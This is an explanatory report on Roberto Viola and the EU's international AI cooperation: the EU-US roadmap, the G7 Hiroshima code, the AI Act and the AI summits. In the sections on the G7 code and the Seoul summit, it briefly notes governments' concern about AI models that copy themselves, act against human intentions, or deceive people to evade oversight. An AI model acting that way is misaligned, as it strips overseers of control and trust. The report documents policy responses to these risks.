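# Roberto Viola and the EU's international cooperation on AI safety

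## Viola's post and the EU-US roadmap on trustworthy AI, from 2021

Roberto Viola is an Italian civil servant who heads the European Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposes EU laws, enforces some of them and handles much of the EU's business with other governments. Since 2021 that business has included the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with a joint EU-US forum on trade and technology. The forum was followed by a G7 code of conduct, a series of international summits and a network of government bodies that test advanced AI models.

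Viola's background is in telecommunications. According to *Roberto Viola*, an OECD speaker biography, he worked at AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, and was its secretary general from 2005 to 2012. He then moved to DG CONNECT as deputy director-general and has led it since 2015. He was still director-general on 1 October 2026, when *Tlc*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, quoted him on the importance of fibre networks.

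### What a director-general can and cannot do

A director-general is the most senior permanent official in a Commission department. The College, the body of commissioners, sits above the departments and takes the political decisions. When Ursula von der Leyen became Commission President, she set out this division in the European Commission's *Working methods* (2019), which gives the College political responsibility and directors-general responsibility for "operational implementation". According to EU Monitor's *College of Commissioners*, commissioners decide collectively and answer collectively to the European Parliament, and a commissioner can take a measure in their own name only with the Commission's authorisation.

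Viola can run DG CONNECT, oversee the drafting of proposals, represent the department abroad and sign cooperation documents with foreign ministries. He cannot adopt a law or bind the EU to a treaty, and he does not carry political responsibility for digital policy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, sends the annual progress report on the EU's digital rules to Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*.

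### The AI Office and the AI Act

DG CONNECT both prepares and enforces EU rules. According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, it enforces the rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI. The AI Office, which EU Matrix's staff listing shows as a directorate of DG CONNECT, does this for the most capable AI models. The office uses powers that the law gives to the Commission, and its staff work in Viola's department, so it is not an independent regulator or a separate agency.

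The law in question is the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it concerns general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products, such as those behind chatbots. The main dates for these models are:

- 2 August 2025, when the duties of companies that provide them began to apply;
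- 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties;
- 2 August 2027, the deadline in the Act as adopted for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

Under those powers the Commission can evaluate a model, demand information from its provider, require the provider to correct a problem and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The office has more than 125 staff in six units, one of them for AI safety, and an adviser for international affairs. It works with similar institutions in other countries and supports international agreements on AI. Foreign governments that cooperate with the office are dealing with a law enforcer, which is unusual among the bodies that governments have set up to study advanced AI. The rules are still changing. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, in a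 package called the AI omnibus, and the EU's institutions reached a political agreement on them on 7 May 2026.

### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021, when the AI Act was still a new proposal. Ministers, commissioners and officials from both sides used the TTC to coordinate trade and technology policy, but it had no power to make rules for either side. Politicians led the ministerial meetings, and officials did the detailed work in groups between meetings.

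Senior EU and US representatives met companies, academics and civil society groups at the fourth ministerial meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, in May 2023. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) lists Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, both executive vice-presidents of the Commission, for the EU, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai for the US. It does not list Viola. Vestager, a politician, also announced the plan for a voluntary AI code of conduct, work that Raimondo expected to feed into the G7.

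Before the Luleå meeting, DG CONNECT officials presented the TTC's main plan on AI to outside groups, together with colleagues from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. *TTC Working Group 1*, a one-page account of the event from the Trade and Technology Dialogue, an EU-funded project that organised contact between the TTC and the public, names the two institutions but no individual speakers.

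### What the Joint Roadmap contained

The plan they presented was the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). The two sides had announced in May 2022 that they would write a roadmap, and it is dated 1 December of that year. It has seven pages and an appendix, and nearly all its commitments are things the parties "intend", "expect" or "plan" to do. To carry them out, the parties proposed three expert groups, one on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on monitoring risks, each with its own work plan.

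Under the roadmap, officials would first map how key EU and US documents and international standards used words such as risk, harm, bias, robustness and safety, and would later develop a shared understanding of them. Without shared definitions, two laboratories cannot compare their measurements of a system's robustness, and a company selling in both markets has to describe the same product twice. This work produced the plan's clearest result, a joint terminology. The two sides published the first edition, with 65 terms, on 31 May 2023 during the Luleå meeting, and a revised edition in April 2024.

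The next item was a **common hub of metrics and tools**, a public online collection of ways to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy and methods for managing risk. It used a broad definition of "tools" from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had adopted its own AI principles. The definition covered technical instruments, procedures and training. The experts would first agree on criteria for what to include, then add metrics and keep the collection up to date. They would also support studies of existing tools to find out where methods were missing. At the stakeholder event, DG CONNECT and NIST described the hub as a longer-term goal. No public version appears to have followed.

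**International standards.** Technical standards are documents, usually written by committees of experts, that specify how to build or test something. The EU and the US planned to survey the AI standards that mattered to them, look at how much each side was contributing, and pick some for joint work, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. They also promised to bring more experts into the standards bodies, including people from small companies and from communities that AI systems affect. They had a commercial motive as well as a safety one, since a common standard lowers the cost of selling across the Atlantic. Any influence they had is hard to measure, because other organisations write the standards and neither the EU's name nor the US's appears on them.

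The roadmap's last strand, on tracking risks, was the closest to what people now call AI safety. It proposed a tracker of existing and emerging risks, and a set of tests that both sides could use. The tracker would be built from reports of incidents and harms and extended as new risks came to light, including "compound risks" that arise when several AI systems interact. The roadmap acknowledged several obstacles to testing. An accuracy figure does not settle whether a system is fit for use, because an error rate that is harmless in one setting may be unacceptable in another. The roadmap also cited the speed of technical change and the "emergent capabilities" of large models, which appear as models grow without anyone having designed them in. In the short term, the experts were to agree on a method for the tracker, and in the long term they were to create benchmarks and forecast future risks.

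That passage on large models is brief because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only the day before the date on the roadmap. The Trade and Technology Dialogue noted that questions at the stakeholder event a few months later covered ChatGPT and similar systems, as well as whether the plan could adapt to new risks. In Luleå the discussion had moved almost entirely to large models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the officials there that AI was progressing fast but was poorly measured. He urged the EU and the US first to fund the development of evaluations together and eventually to adopt a common set. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, wanted them to expand the joint tracking of risks and incidents. Both were asking for more of what the roadmap had already promised, which suggests that its testing and tracking work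 was at an early stage. As with the hub, there is no sign of a publicly available tracker.

### What agreeing on "risk" does and does not settle

The roadmap's appendix compares the two sides' starting points on "risk", a good test of how far a shared vocabulary can go. The US starting point was NIST's draft AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework defined risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, a wording NIST adapted from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. The EU starting point was the proposed AI Act, under which a system's classification as "high-risk" would depend on its intended purpose and on the severity and probability of the possible harm.

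NIST's definition of risk and the EU's proposal both include probability and severity, so the two sides could easily agree on a common definition. They still differed in scope. NIST counted both positive and negative consequences, so risk included opportunities as well as threats, whereas the EU's proposal was about harm to safety and fundamental rights. Drafters can address a difference like that with a sentence or a note.

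It is harder to reconcile what the EU and the US do once they have agreed on terms. Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants, and engineers in Brussels and Washington use the same definition and metric to reach the same estimate of how often it will wrongly reject qualified people. The EU's proposal listed employment as a high-risk area, so the company would have had to set up a risk management system, use high-quality data, document the software, provide for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before putting the software on the market. Depending on the type of system, the company could have carried out the assessment itself or would have needed an outside certification body.

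Under NIST's framework, the same estimate would have triggered no duty, though the company might still have had obligations under other US laws. The framework was "not a compliance mechanism", and one of its purposes was to help organisations decide their own "risk tolerance", NIST's term for an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. In the EU, lawmakers would have made much of that decision for the company in advance.

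In the roadmap, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council acknowledged that the two sides may differ on three matters: who should assess risk, who is legally responsible for setting up a risk management system, and how to balance regulation against voluntary measures. These matters cover most of what a company would want to know about its obligations. A glossary makes such differences easier to see and can save engineers some duplicated work, but it doesn't resolve the differences.

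### The consumer groups' objection

Consumer organisations welcomed voluntary cooperation between EU and US regulators but had serious concerns about the roadmap. They mainly feared that aligning the two approaches could weaken protection on both sides of the Atlantic. They pointed out that EU product law already defined words such as "safety" and "risk", and that only the EU's Court of Justice could give a binding interpretation of them. Other terms were still under negotiation in the AI Act and in bills before the US Congress. If TTC officials settled on a narrow definition of "bias" first, it might exclude kinds of discrimination that EU law was supposed to cover. The organisations thought elected legislators should decide such important definitions.

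The groups also objected that the roadmap did not specify who should carry out risk assessments. They saw a conflict of interest in leaving the task to companies eager to get their products to market, and wanted independent assessment at least for higher-risk systems. They added that officials had not consulted most consumer groups while drafting the text.

Officials' answer to the first point was that the hub, in the roadmap's words, "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". The parties also intended all the activities to be compatible with each side's own laws. DG CONNECT and NIST went further at the stakeholder event. The summary of their presentation reads, "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards".

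This is legally correct, since a TTC glossary could not change the AI Act or bind the Court of Justice. But it does not fully answer the worry, because a shared definition could still affect EU practice indirectly. According to the roadmap's appendix, European standards bodies would write technical standards to support the AI Act's requirements, and could adopt suitable international standards for this purpose. The roadmap also committed both sides to work together on international standards, using their common terms. A definition agreed in the TTC could therefore influence how companies show that they comply with EU law, even if the TTC never produced a standard. Whether this would weaken protection depends on the definition, and the consumer groups' example of "bias" was hypothetical. Their demand for a seat in the expert groups was the more practical part of the criticism, since members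 of those groups could have caught a bad definition early.

The complaint about independent checking went largely unanswered. The roadmap let each side decide who was responsible for assessing risks, which protected the EU's freedom to require outside assessment but did nothing to encourage it elsewhere.

### The arrangement Viola signed

On 27 January 2023, two months after the roadmap, Viola signed a separate document, the Administrative Arrangement on Artificial Intelligence for the Public Good between DG CONNECT and the US State Department. The virtual ceremony took place simultaneously at the White House and in Brussels, and the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023) includes a picture of Viola signing. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, made the accompanying political statement. An administrative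 arrangement is a non-binding cooperation document between government departments, of a kind that an official at Viola's level can sign.

Its subject was research into useful applications of AI, in five fields:

- extreme weather and climate change;
- natural disasters and emergency response;
- health and medicine;
- the running of electricity grids;
- agriculture.

In farming, for instance, researchers might model soil, weather and insect trends to improve harvests and use less pesticide and fertiliser. The two sides also planned to share findings and resources with partner countries that lacked the capacity to do such work. The European Commission left implementation to "relevant US and EU institutions and agencies".

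The announcement is relevant because it gave the two governments' researchers another reason to work together, and because it is a clear case of Viola, rather than a commissioner, acting for the EU. It is not an agreement on AI safety. Better flood prediction may save lives, but the announcement contains nothing about testing dangerous capabilities or monitoring the companies that build advanced models.

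### After the sixth ministerial meeting

The revised terminology came out at the TTC's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Ministers did not meet again before the US administration changed in January 2025, and the TTC's present standing is unclear. Its reliance on ministers' willingness to keep meeting was always a weakness, because the roadmap's long-term goals, such as maintaining the hub and forecasting future risks, needed years of steady work by officials on both sides.

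By then, contact on AI safety had begun to move to more specialised bodies. The AI Office opened a technical dialogue with the US AI Safety Institute in July 2024, and that November the two became founding members of an international network of government bodies that test AI models. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of NIST, the agency that had presented the roadmap alongside DG CONNECT.

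## The G7 code of conduct for AI developers, from 2023

Vestager announced a voluntary code of conduct in Luleå on 31 May 2023. It would cover the years before companies had to follow the AI Act, which EU lawmakers were still negotiating. According to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023), Vestager wanted non-binding international standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency, which the EU and the US would jointly propose to the G7 leaders. She promised a draft "within weeks" and hoped to bring in Canada, the UK, Japan and India, according to The Times of Israel's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence*. The same article reports Blinken's remark that governments almost always need time to work out how to regulate a new technology.

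The written outcome of the meeting was more cautious. The AI section of USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) does not mention a code. The two sides agreed only to give more weight in their roadmap to generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and to make that work complement a process the G7 had just begun. The G7 published a code five months later, but no separate EU-US code appeared.

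### From Hiroshima to the leaders' endorsement

The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. The EU takes part in its work but never holds the rotating presidency. Commission presidents have attended the summits since 1977, originally because the member states had handed trade policy to the European level and the European countries in the G7 could no longer settle it by themselves. Similarly, France, Germany and Italy cannot promise much about the rules for AI companies in Europe without the Commission, which proposes those rules for all 27 member states.

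G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Digital ministers did most of the work over the summer. The Commission's part included surveying interested groups on the draft, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct*. The alliance, which represents small technology companies, responded by asking for more ambition. The survey results informed eleven guiding principles, which became the basis for the code, according to ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023). It is unclear how much of the final wording came from the Commission.

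The leaders endorsed both documents on 30 October 2023. In their statement, the G7 (2023) called on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the code, and promised to review and update it. Von der Leyen endorsed the statement for the EU. In the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), she urged developers to "sign and implement" the code as soon as possible, although the code contains no procedure for signing. The Commission presented the code as a complement to the AI Act.

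### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and addresses organisations that build "the most advanced AI systems". It sets no threshold for what counts as advanced. Its eleven actions fall into six groups:

- Testing and reducing risks (actions 1 and 2). Developers should find, evaluate and reduce risks before release, and afterwards keep watching for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, for instance by paying outsiders who report flaws.
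- Reporting (actions 3 to 5). They should publish a report on each significant new release, including its limits and test results, share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities, and disclose their policies for managing risk.
- Security (action 6). They should protect their systems against hackers and dishonest employees, especially the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
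- Marking AI-generated content (action 7). Where it is technically feasible, they should use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI output.
- Research and standards (actions 8 to 10). They should invest in safety research, build systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease, and contribute to international technical standards.
- Data (action 11). They should manage the quality of training data and safeguard personal data and intellectual property.

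Action 1, the most specific, lists the risks developers should look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, bias and disinformation. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

The introduction to the code also comes close to banning some AI systems. It states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that facilitate terrorism, undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety. But the G7 did not appoint anyone to decide whether a particular system fits that description.

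### One action, from the G7 text to EU law

Under action 1 of the code, companies should test their AI models for risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They should test in a secure environment at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should also reduce the risks they find and document the work. The G7 left companies to judge how much testing is enough and when a remaining risk is "unreasonable".

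A company that decides to report on its practices fills in a questionnaire from the OECD. The current version, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, asks whether the company has set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and how it decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. Other questions cover who has the authority to release a model, on what evidence, and whether any national AI safety institute took part in testing. The questionnaire's definition of red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker, is credited to the TTC in 2024, so at least one piece of the EU-US terminology is still in use.

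The AI Act turns a similar list of tasks into legal duties, but for fewer companies. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure.

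The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet those duties. It has sections on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In the example, a company that has signed the safety section would write down in advance how it will judge the biological risk, set the level of risk it will accept, and give the AI Office a report on the model.

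| Text | Who must act | Who checks | If the company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, action 1 | Nobody is obliged to; developers "should" | Nobody | No penalty |
| OECD questionnaire | Organisations that choose to report | Anyone who reads the published answers | Its name does not appear on the OECD's list |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | The AI Office | The Commission can demand information and corrections, restrict the model, or impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
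| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed | The AI Office | The duties in the Act still apply, and the company must show compliance in another way |

Both codes are voluntary, but refusing them has different consequences. Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral committed to the EU code and Meta declined, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google signs EU code of conduct for AI*. The Commission offers signatories lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta gave up these benefits but is still subject to the AI Act. A company that ignores the G7 code is not subject to a comparable law unless it sells in a place that has one.

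That advantage of the EU's approach still depends on officials using their powers. Before the rules applied, the think tank interface wrote in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code's effect would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge by.

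### Who has reported to the OECD

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. In March 2024 its ministers gave the task to the OECD, which tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries and opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025. That April the OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) names all 19, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school in Korea.

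The OECD (2025) concluded from the first reports that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. The OECD does not verify the answers, so this conclusion rests on what companies chose to write. The reports were also hard to compare. Most of the questions called for free text, and Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure.

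Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in May 2026, added tick-boxes to many of the questions, so readers can now count how many organisations claim a given practice and read how each describes it. The OECD also made the form easier for small companies and added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each reported a second time. Growth has come mostly from companies that use AI or build applications with it, rather than from developers of the most advanced models. Of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in 2026, ten are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, probably in part because France held the G7 presidency that year.

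Meta and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, have never reported, and neither has any Chinese developer. Mistral, the EU's best-known model developer, has signed the EU code but has not reported under the G7 one, although the OECD (2026) listed it in May among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to do so. It may still report. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, submissions remain open, and the next deadline, for reports that will feed into an OECD analysis, is 15 January 2027.

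### Is a voluntary code worth having?

The main criticism of the G7 code is that it is too vague to break and that nobody enforces it. The text often uses phrases such as "as appropriate", and a company can satisfy most of the actions by interpreting them in its own way. In a statement to G7 leaders in June 2025, CAIDP welcomed the company reports as a step towards accountability but warned that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that developers of general-purpose models do not, by default, give legally binding commitments on reliability and quality, which matters to small companies that build products on those models.

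Defenders answer that the code was never a replacement for legislation. The G7 members had different legal systems and no prospect of a shared law, and the text expressly lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes the wider package that includes the code as the first of its kind agreed by the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. The code's reach has also grown beyond the G7, and by March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group, which Japan set up to support the Hiroshima process.

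Some evidence supports the common-reference argument. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80% of the questions were on matters the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, were strongly or partly aligned with it. A company can therefore reuse some of its EU paperwork when it reports to the OECD.

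The benefit is mostly one-way. The OECD states that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company cannot use one to meet its obligations under the AI Act. Hersey also found companies that named EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The binding law may therefore influence company behaviour more than the voluntary code does, in which case the code's main contribution is to make the results public in a format that people outside the EU can use. That is useful, but the G7's list of risks seems to call for much more.

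According to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese-language *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security, and the chair issued a statement on the safety of the most advanced models. One option in the statement was a high-level group of experts.

### Viola on binding rules and foreign partners

Vestager made the promise in Luleå and von der Leyen endorsed the result. Viola's known public remarks on the subject came later, in January 2024, when he spoke about regulating AI at a technology conference in Munich, a month after EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act. The organiser, DLD (2024), published a video of the talk.

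He set out his position that September in an interview with Armangau for Euronews, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*. The AI Act had been in force for about a month, and von der Leyen was forming a new College of Commissioners. Asked what more the EU needed to do on AI, Viola talked first about computing infrastructure and getting smaller companies to use the technology. He then said, "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed." He considered the AI Act already comprehensive and said the priority for the time being should be to enforce existing rules.

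The interviewer then asked whether enforcement rules should be harmonised globally to some degree. Viola agreed, but described something looser than common enforcement. He wanted a "shared understanding" with partners and allies of how to govern AI, and a coalition of like-minded countries built on contacts between their AI safety offices. He named the US, the UK, Japan, Korea and Canada, all G7 members except Korea. He mentioned the G7's own work only at the end, saying that the Commission was "active in implementing the G-7 principles".

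Viola's first priorities were to enforce the AI Act at home and work with foreign safety offices, with the G7 principles as an addition. He did not offer voluntary codes as an alternative to law or discuss their weaknesses. He also left room for changing the existing rules, since he wanted regulation to be "straightforward yet effective". Fourteen months later, the Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act.

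## The EU at the AI summits and the UN dialogue, from November 2023

Two days after the G7 leaders endorsed their code, a larger group of governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit. The British hosts invited China as well as the G7 members, and the EU took part in its own right. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In July 2026 the United Nations (UN) held a separate dialogue on governing AI, open to all its members, and Viola delivered the EU's statement there.

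### Bletchley and Seoul

Von der Leyen spoke for the EU at Bletchley. All 28 countries at the meeting and the EU joined the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six EU member states attended, and the other 21 took part only through the EU. A note at the end of the declaration defines "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, which allowed the EU to join.

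The governments' main concern was "frontier" AI, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either from deliberate misuse or from a model acting against human intentions. Cybersecurity and biotechnology worried them most.

Their promises were much milder than their warning. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a network of researchers, and develop their own risk-based policies, accepting that national approaches might differ. The EU was already negotiating the AI Act, so none of this required it to change its policy.

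On the second day, a smaller group went a little further. The EU and ten countries, not including China, joined ten companies in backing cooperation between governments and developers on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Mistral was the only company from the EU.

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Von der Leyen joined the leaders' session by video, and the EU and ten countries adopted the Seoul Declaration. An attached statement of intent on safety science led to the International Network of AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from a wider group that included the EU signed their own statement. China had sent a representative but did not sign it.

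The ministers were more specific about severe risks than the governments at Bletchley had been. Their examples included models that give non-state actors meaningful help in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe before the next summit.

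Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. Each promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its models before and during training and before release;
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them;
- refuse to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit.

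The promise to stop is the strongest in any summit document, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The signatories included Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, so the commitments covered companies that have never reported under the G7 code. Several companies, including Meta and Amazon, published their frameworks in the days around the Paris summit. The EU later used a similar method in the safety section of its code of practice, but there a regulator reads the resulting frameworks.

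### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Von der Leyen attended with two executive vice-presidents, Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, who is responsible for industrial strategy, according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné*. The secretariat of the Council of the European Union had sent the final declaration to national governments' delegations three days before the summit, in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

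Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The countries included all 27 EU member states, China and India, but not the US or the UK.

The UK and the US refused to sign the declaration for different reasons. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. In his speech at the summit, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and criticised the EU's digital rules. Stronger language on severe risks might have won over the UK, but probably not the US.

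The signatories committed to many aims, including wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, less market concentration and lower environmental costs. Founding members launched a platform for AI in the public interest. The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They repeated an earlier UN commitment to set up a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Of all these commitments, this one affected the EU's later diplomacy most directly.

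The EU's biggest announcement in Paris was InvestAI, a plan presented by von der Leyen to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Most of the money was to come from companies. *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, put the companies' pledge at €150 billion and the public contribution at €58 billion, a total slightly above the announced €200 billion. French President Emmanuel Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment in France the day before the summit opened.

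Virkkunen represented the EU at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and endorsed the leaders' declaration, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The one passage that the Commission quoted from the declaration was about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. Most of its announcement was about other business:

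- an office to connect European companies with Indian technology workers;
- a competition to build large European AI models;
- a call for hospitals to join a network of AI-assisted screening centres;
- an expert forum to map Europe's work on frontier AI.

Global governance got a brief mention, and the testing of dangerous capabilities got none.

### Did the summits turn from safety to investment?

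The EU, China, India and many others signed both the Bletchley and Paris texts, so comparing the two is a fair way to test this claim.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | No statement |
| Human control of AI | Models may not follow human intentions | No statement |
| Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Areas of special concern | No statement |
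| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may amplify | The one risk that signatories promised to keep addressing, under the name "information integrity" |
| Developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | A note of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| Poorer countries | Help to build their AI capacity | A leading priority, with a new platform to support it |

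The claim is right about safety. In Paris the signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not continue it, and their declaration omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The claim is less accurate about investment, which the declaration hardly mentions. The text covers access, jobs, energy and development instead of severe risks, while leaders announced investments around the summit.

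The European Policy Centre welcomed the new funding but thought it should not hide the summit's "real failures". It saw a dramatic shift away from safety, driven by the race between the US and China. It found the lack of substantial safety commitments especially telling because the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley in 2023, had just come out. The governments' joint text made little use of the report.

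The hosts had a serious case for a broader agenda. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made it in a speech in Paris, arguing that a few companies and countries held the power of AI while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", and warning of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A government with no computing capacity and few specialists has little reason to spend a summit discussing models it cannot build or inspect. The French agenda also attracted about twice as many signatory countries as Bletchley's had.

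Governments could have broadened the agenda without dropping the severe risks. Their short text at Bletchley had covered both, with passages on health, education and the digital divide next to the warning about catastrophe. The EU accepted the narrower treatment of risk in Paris only six months before the AI Act's duties on systemic risk began to apply, so its signature there is a poor guide to its policy within the EU.

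### The statement Viola delivered in Geneva

The UN dialogue promised in the Paris declaration opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and lasted two days. More than 170 countries sent representatives, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). Viola took part alongside Deike Potzel, the EU's ambassador.

Viola spoke "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States", so the text, the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), is an agreed position of the EU and 27 governments. It does not show what he himself would have emphasised, and his 2024 Euronews interview is better evidence of that. The choice of a permanent official to speak for the Union is still notable, because commissioners had represented it at Paris and New Delhi.

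The EU began by saying that it wanted the dialogue to rest on a credible scientific baseline, so that governments, companies and others could cooperate and avoid "a race to the bottom, whereby technological advances are pursued at any cost". In such a race, each country or company cuts safeguards for fear that a rival will get ahead by doing so. The EU did not name any country or company as taking part in one.

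The EU then described the benefits of AI, with examples from biotechnology such as designing proteins and finding new uses for existing drugs. It also described its plans for AI factories, gigafactories and data centres, and promoted an "AI-first approach" to the economy. It said frontier AI was reaching capabilities that had been unimaginable a few months or even weeks earlier.

The EU listed a broad range of risks and gave the most space to the danger that AI could manipulate, exploit and harm children. It also warned that attackers could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses. AI consumed growing amounts of energy and water, and its rapid economic growth created financial risks and added to geopolitical tension. Generative AI threatened to replace artists and journalists, who had not yet been adequately paid for the work it was trained on.

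The EU's main proposal was to rely on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN body whose preliminary findings the meeting was considering. In the EU's view, "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one", and governments were making or avoiding important decisions on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The EU thought the panel could give them a common set of facts if it was free of outside influence.

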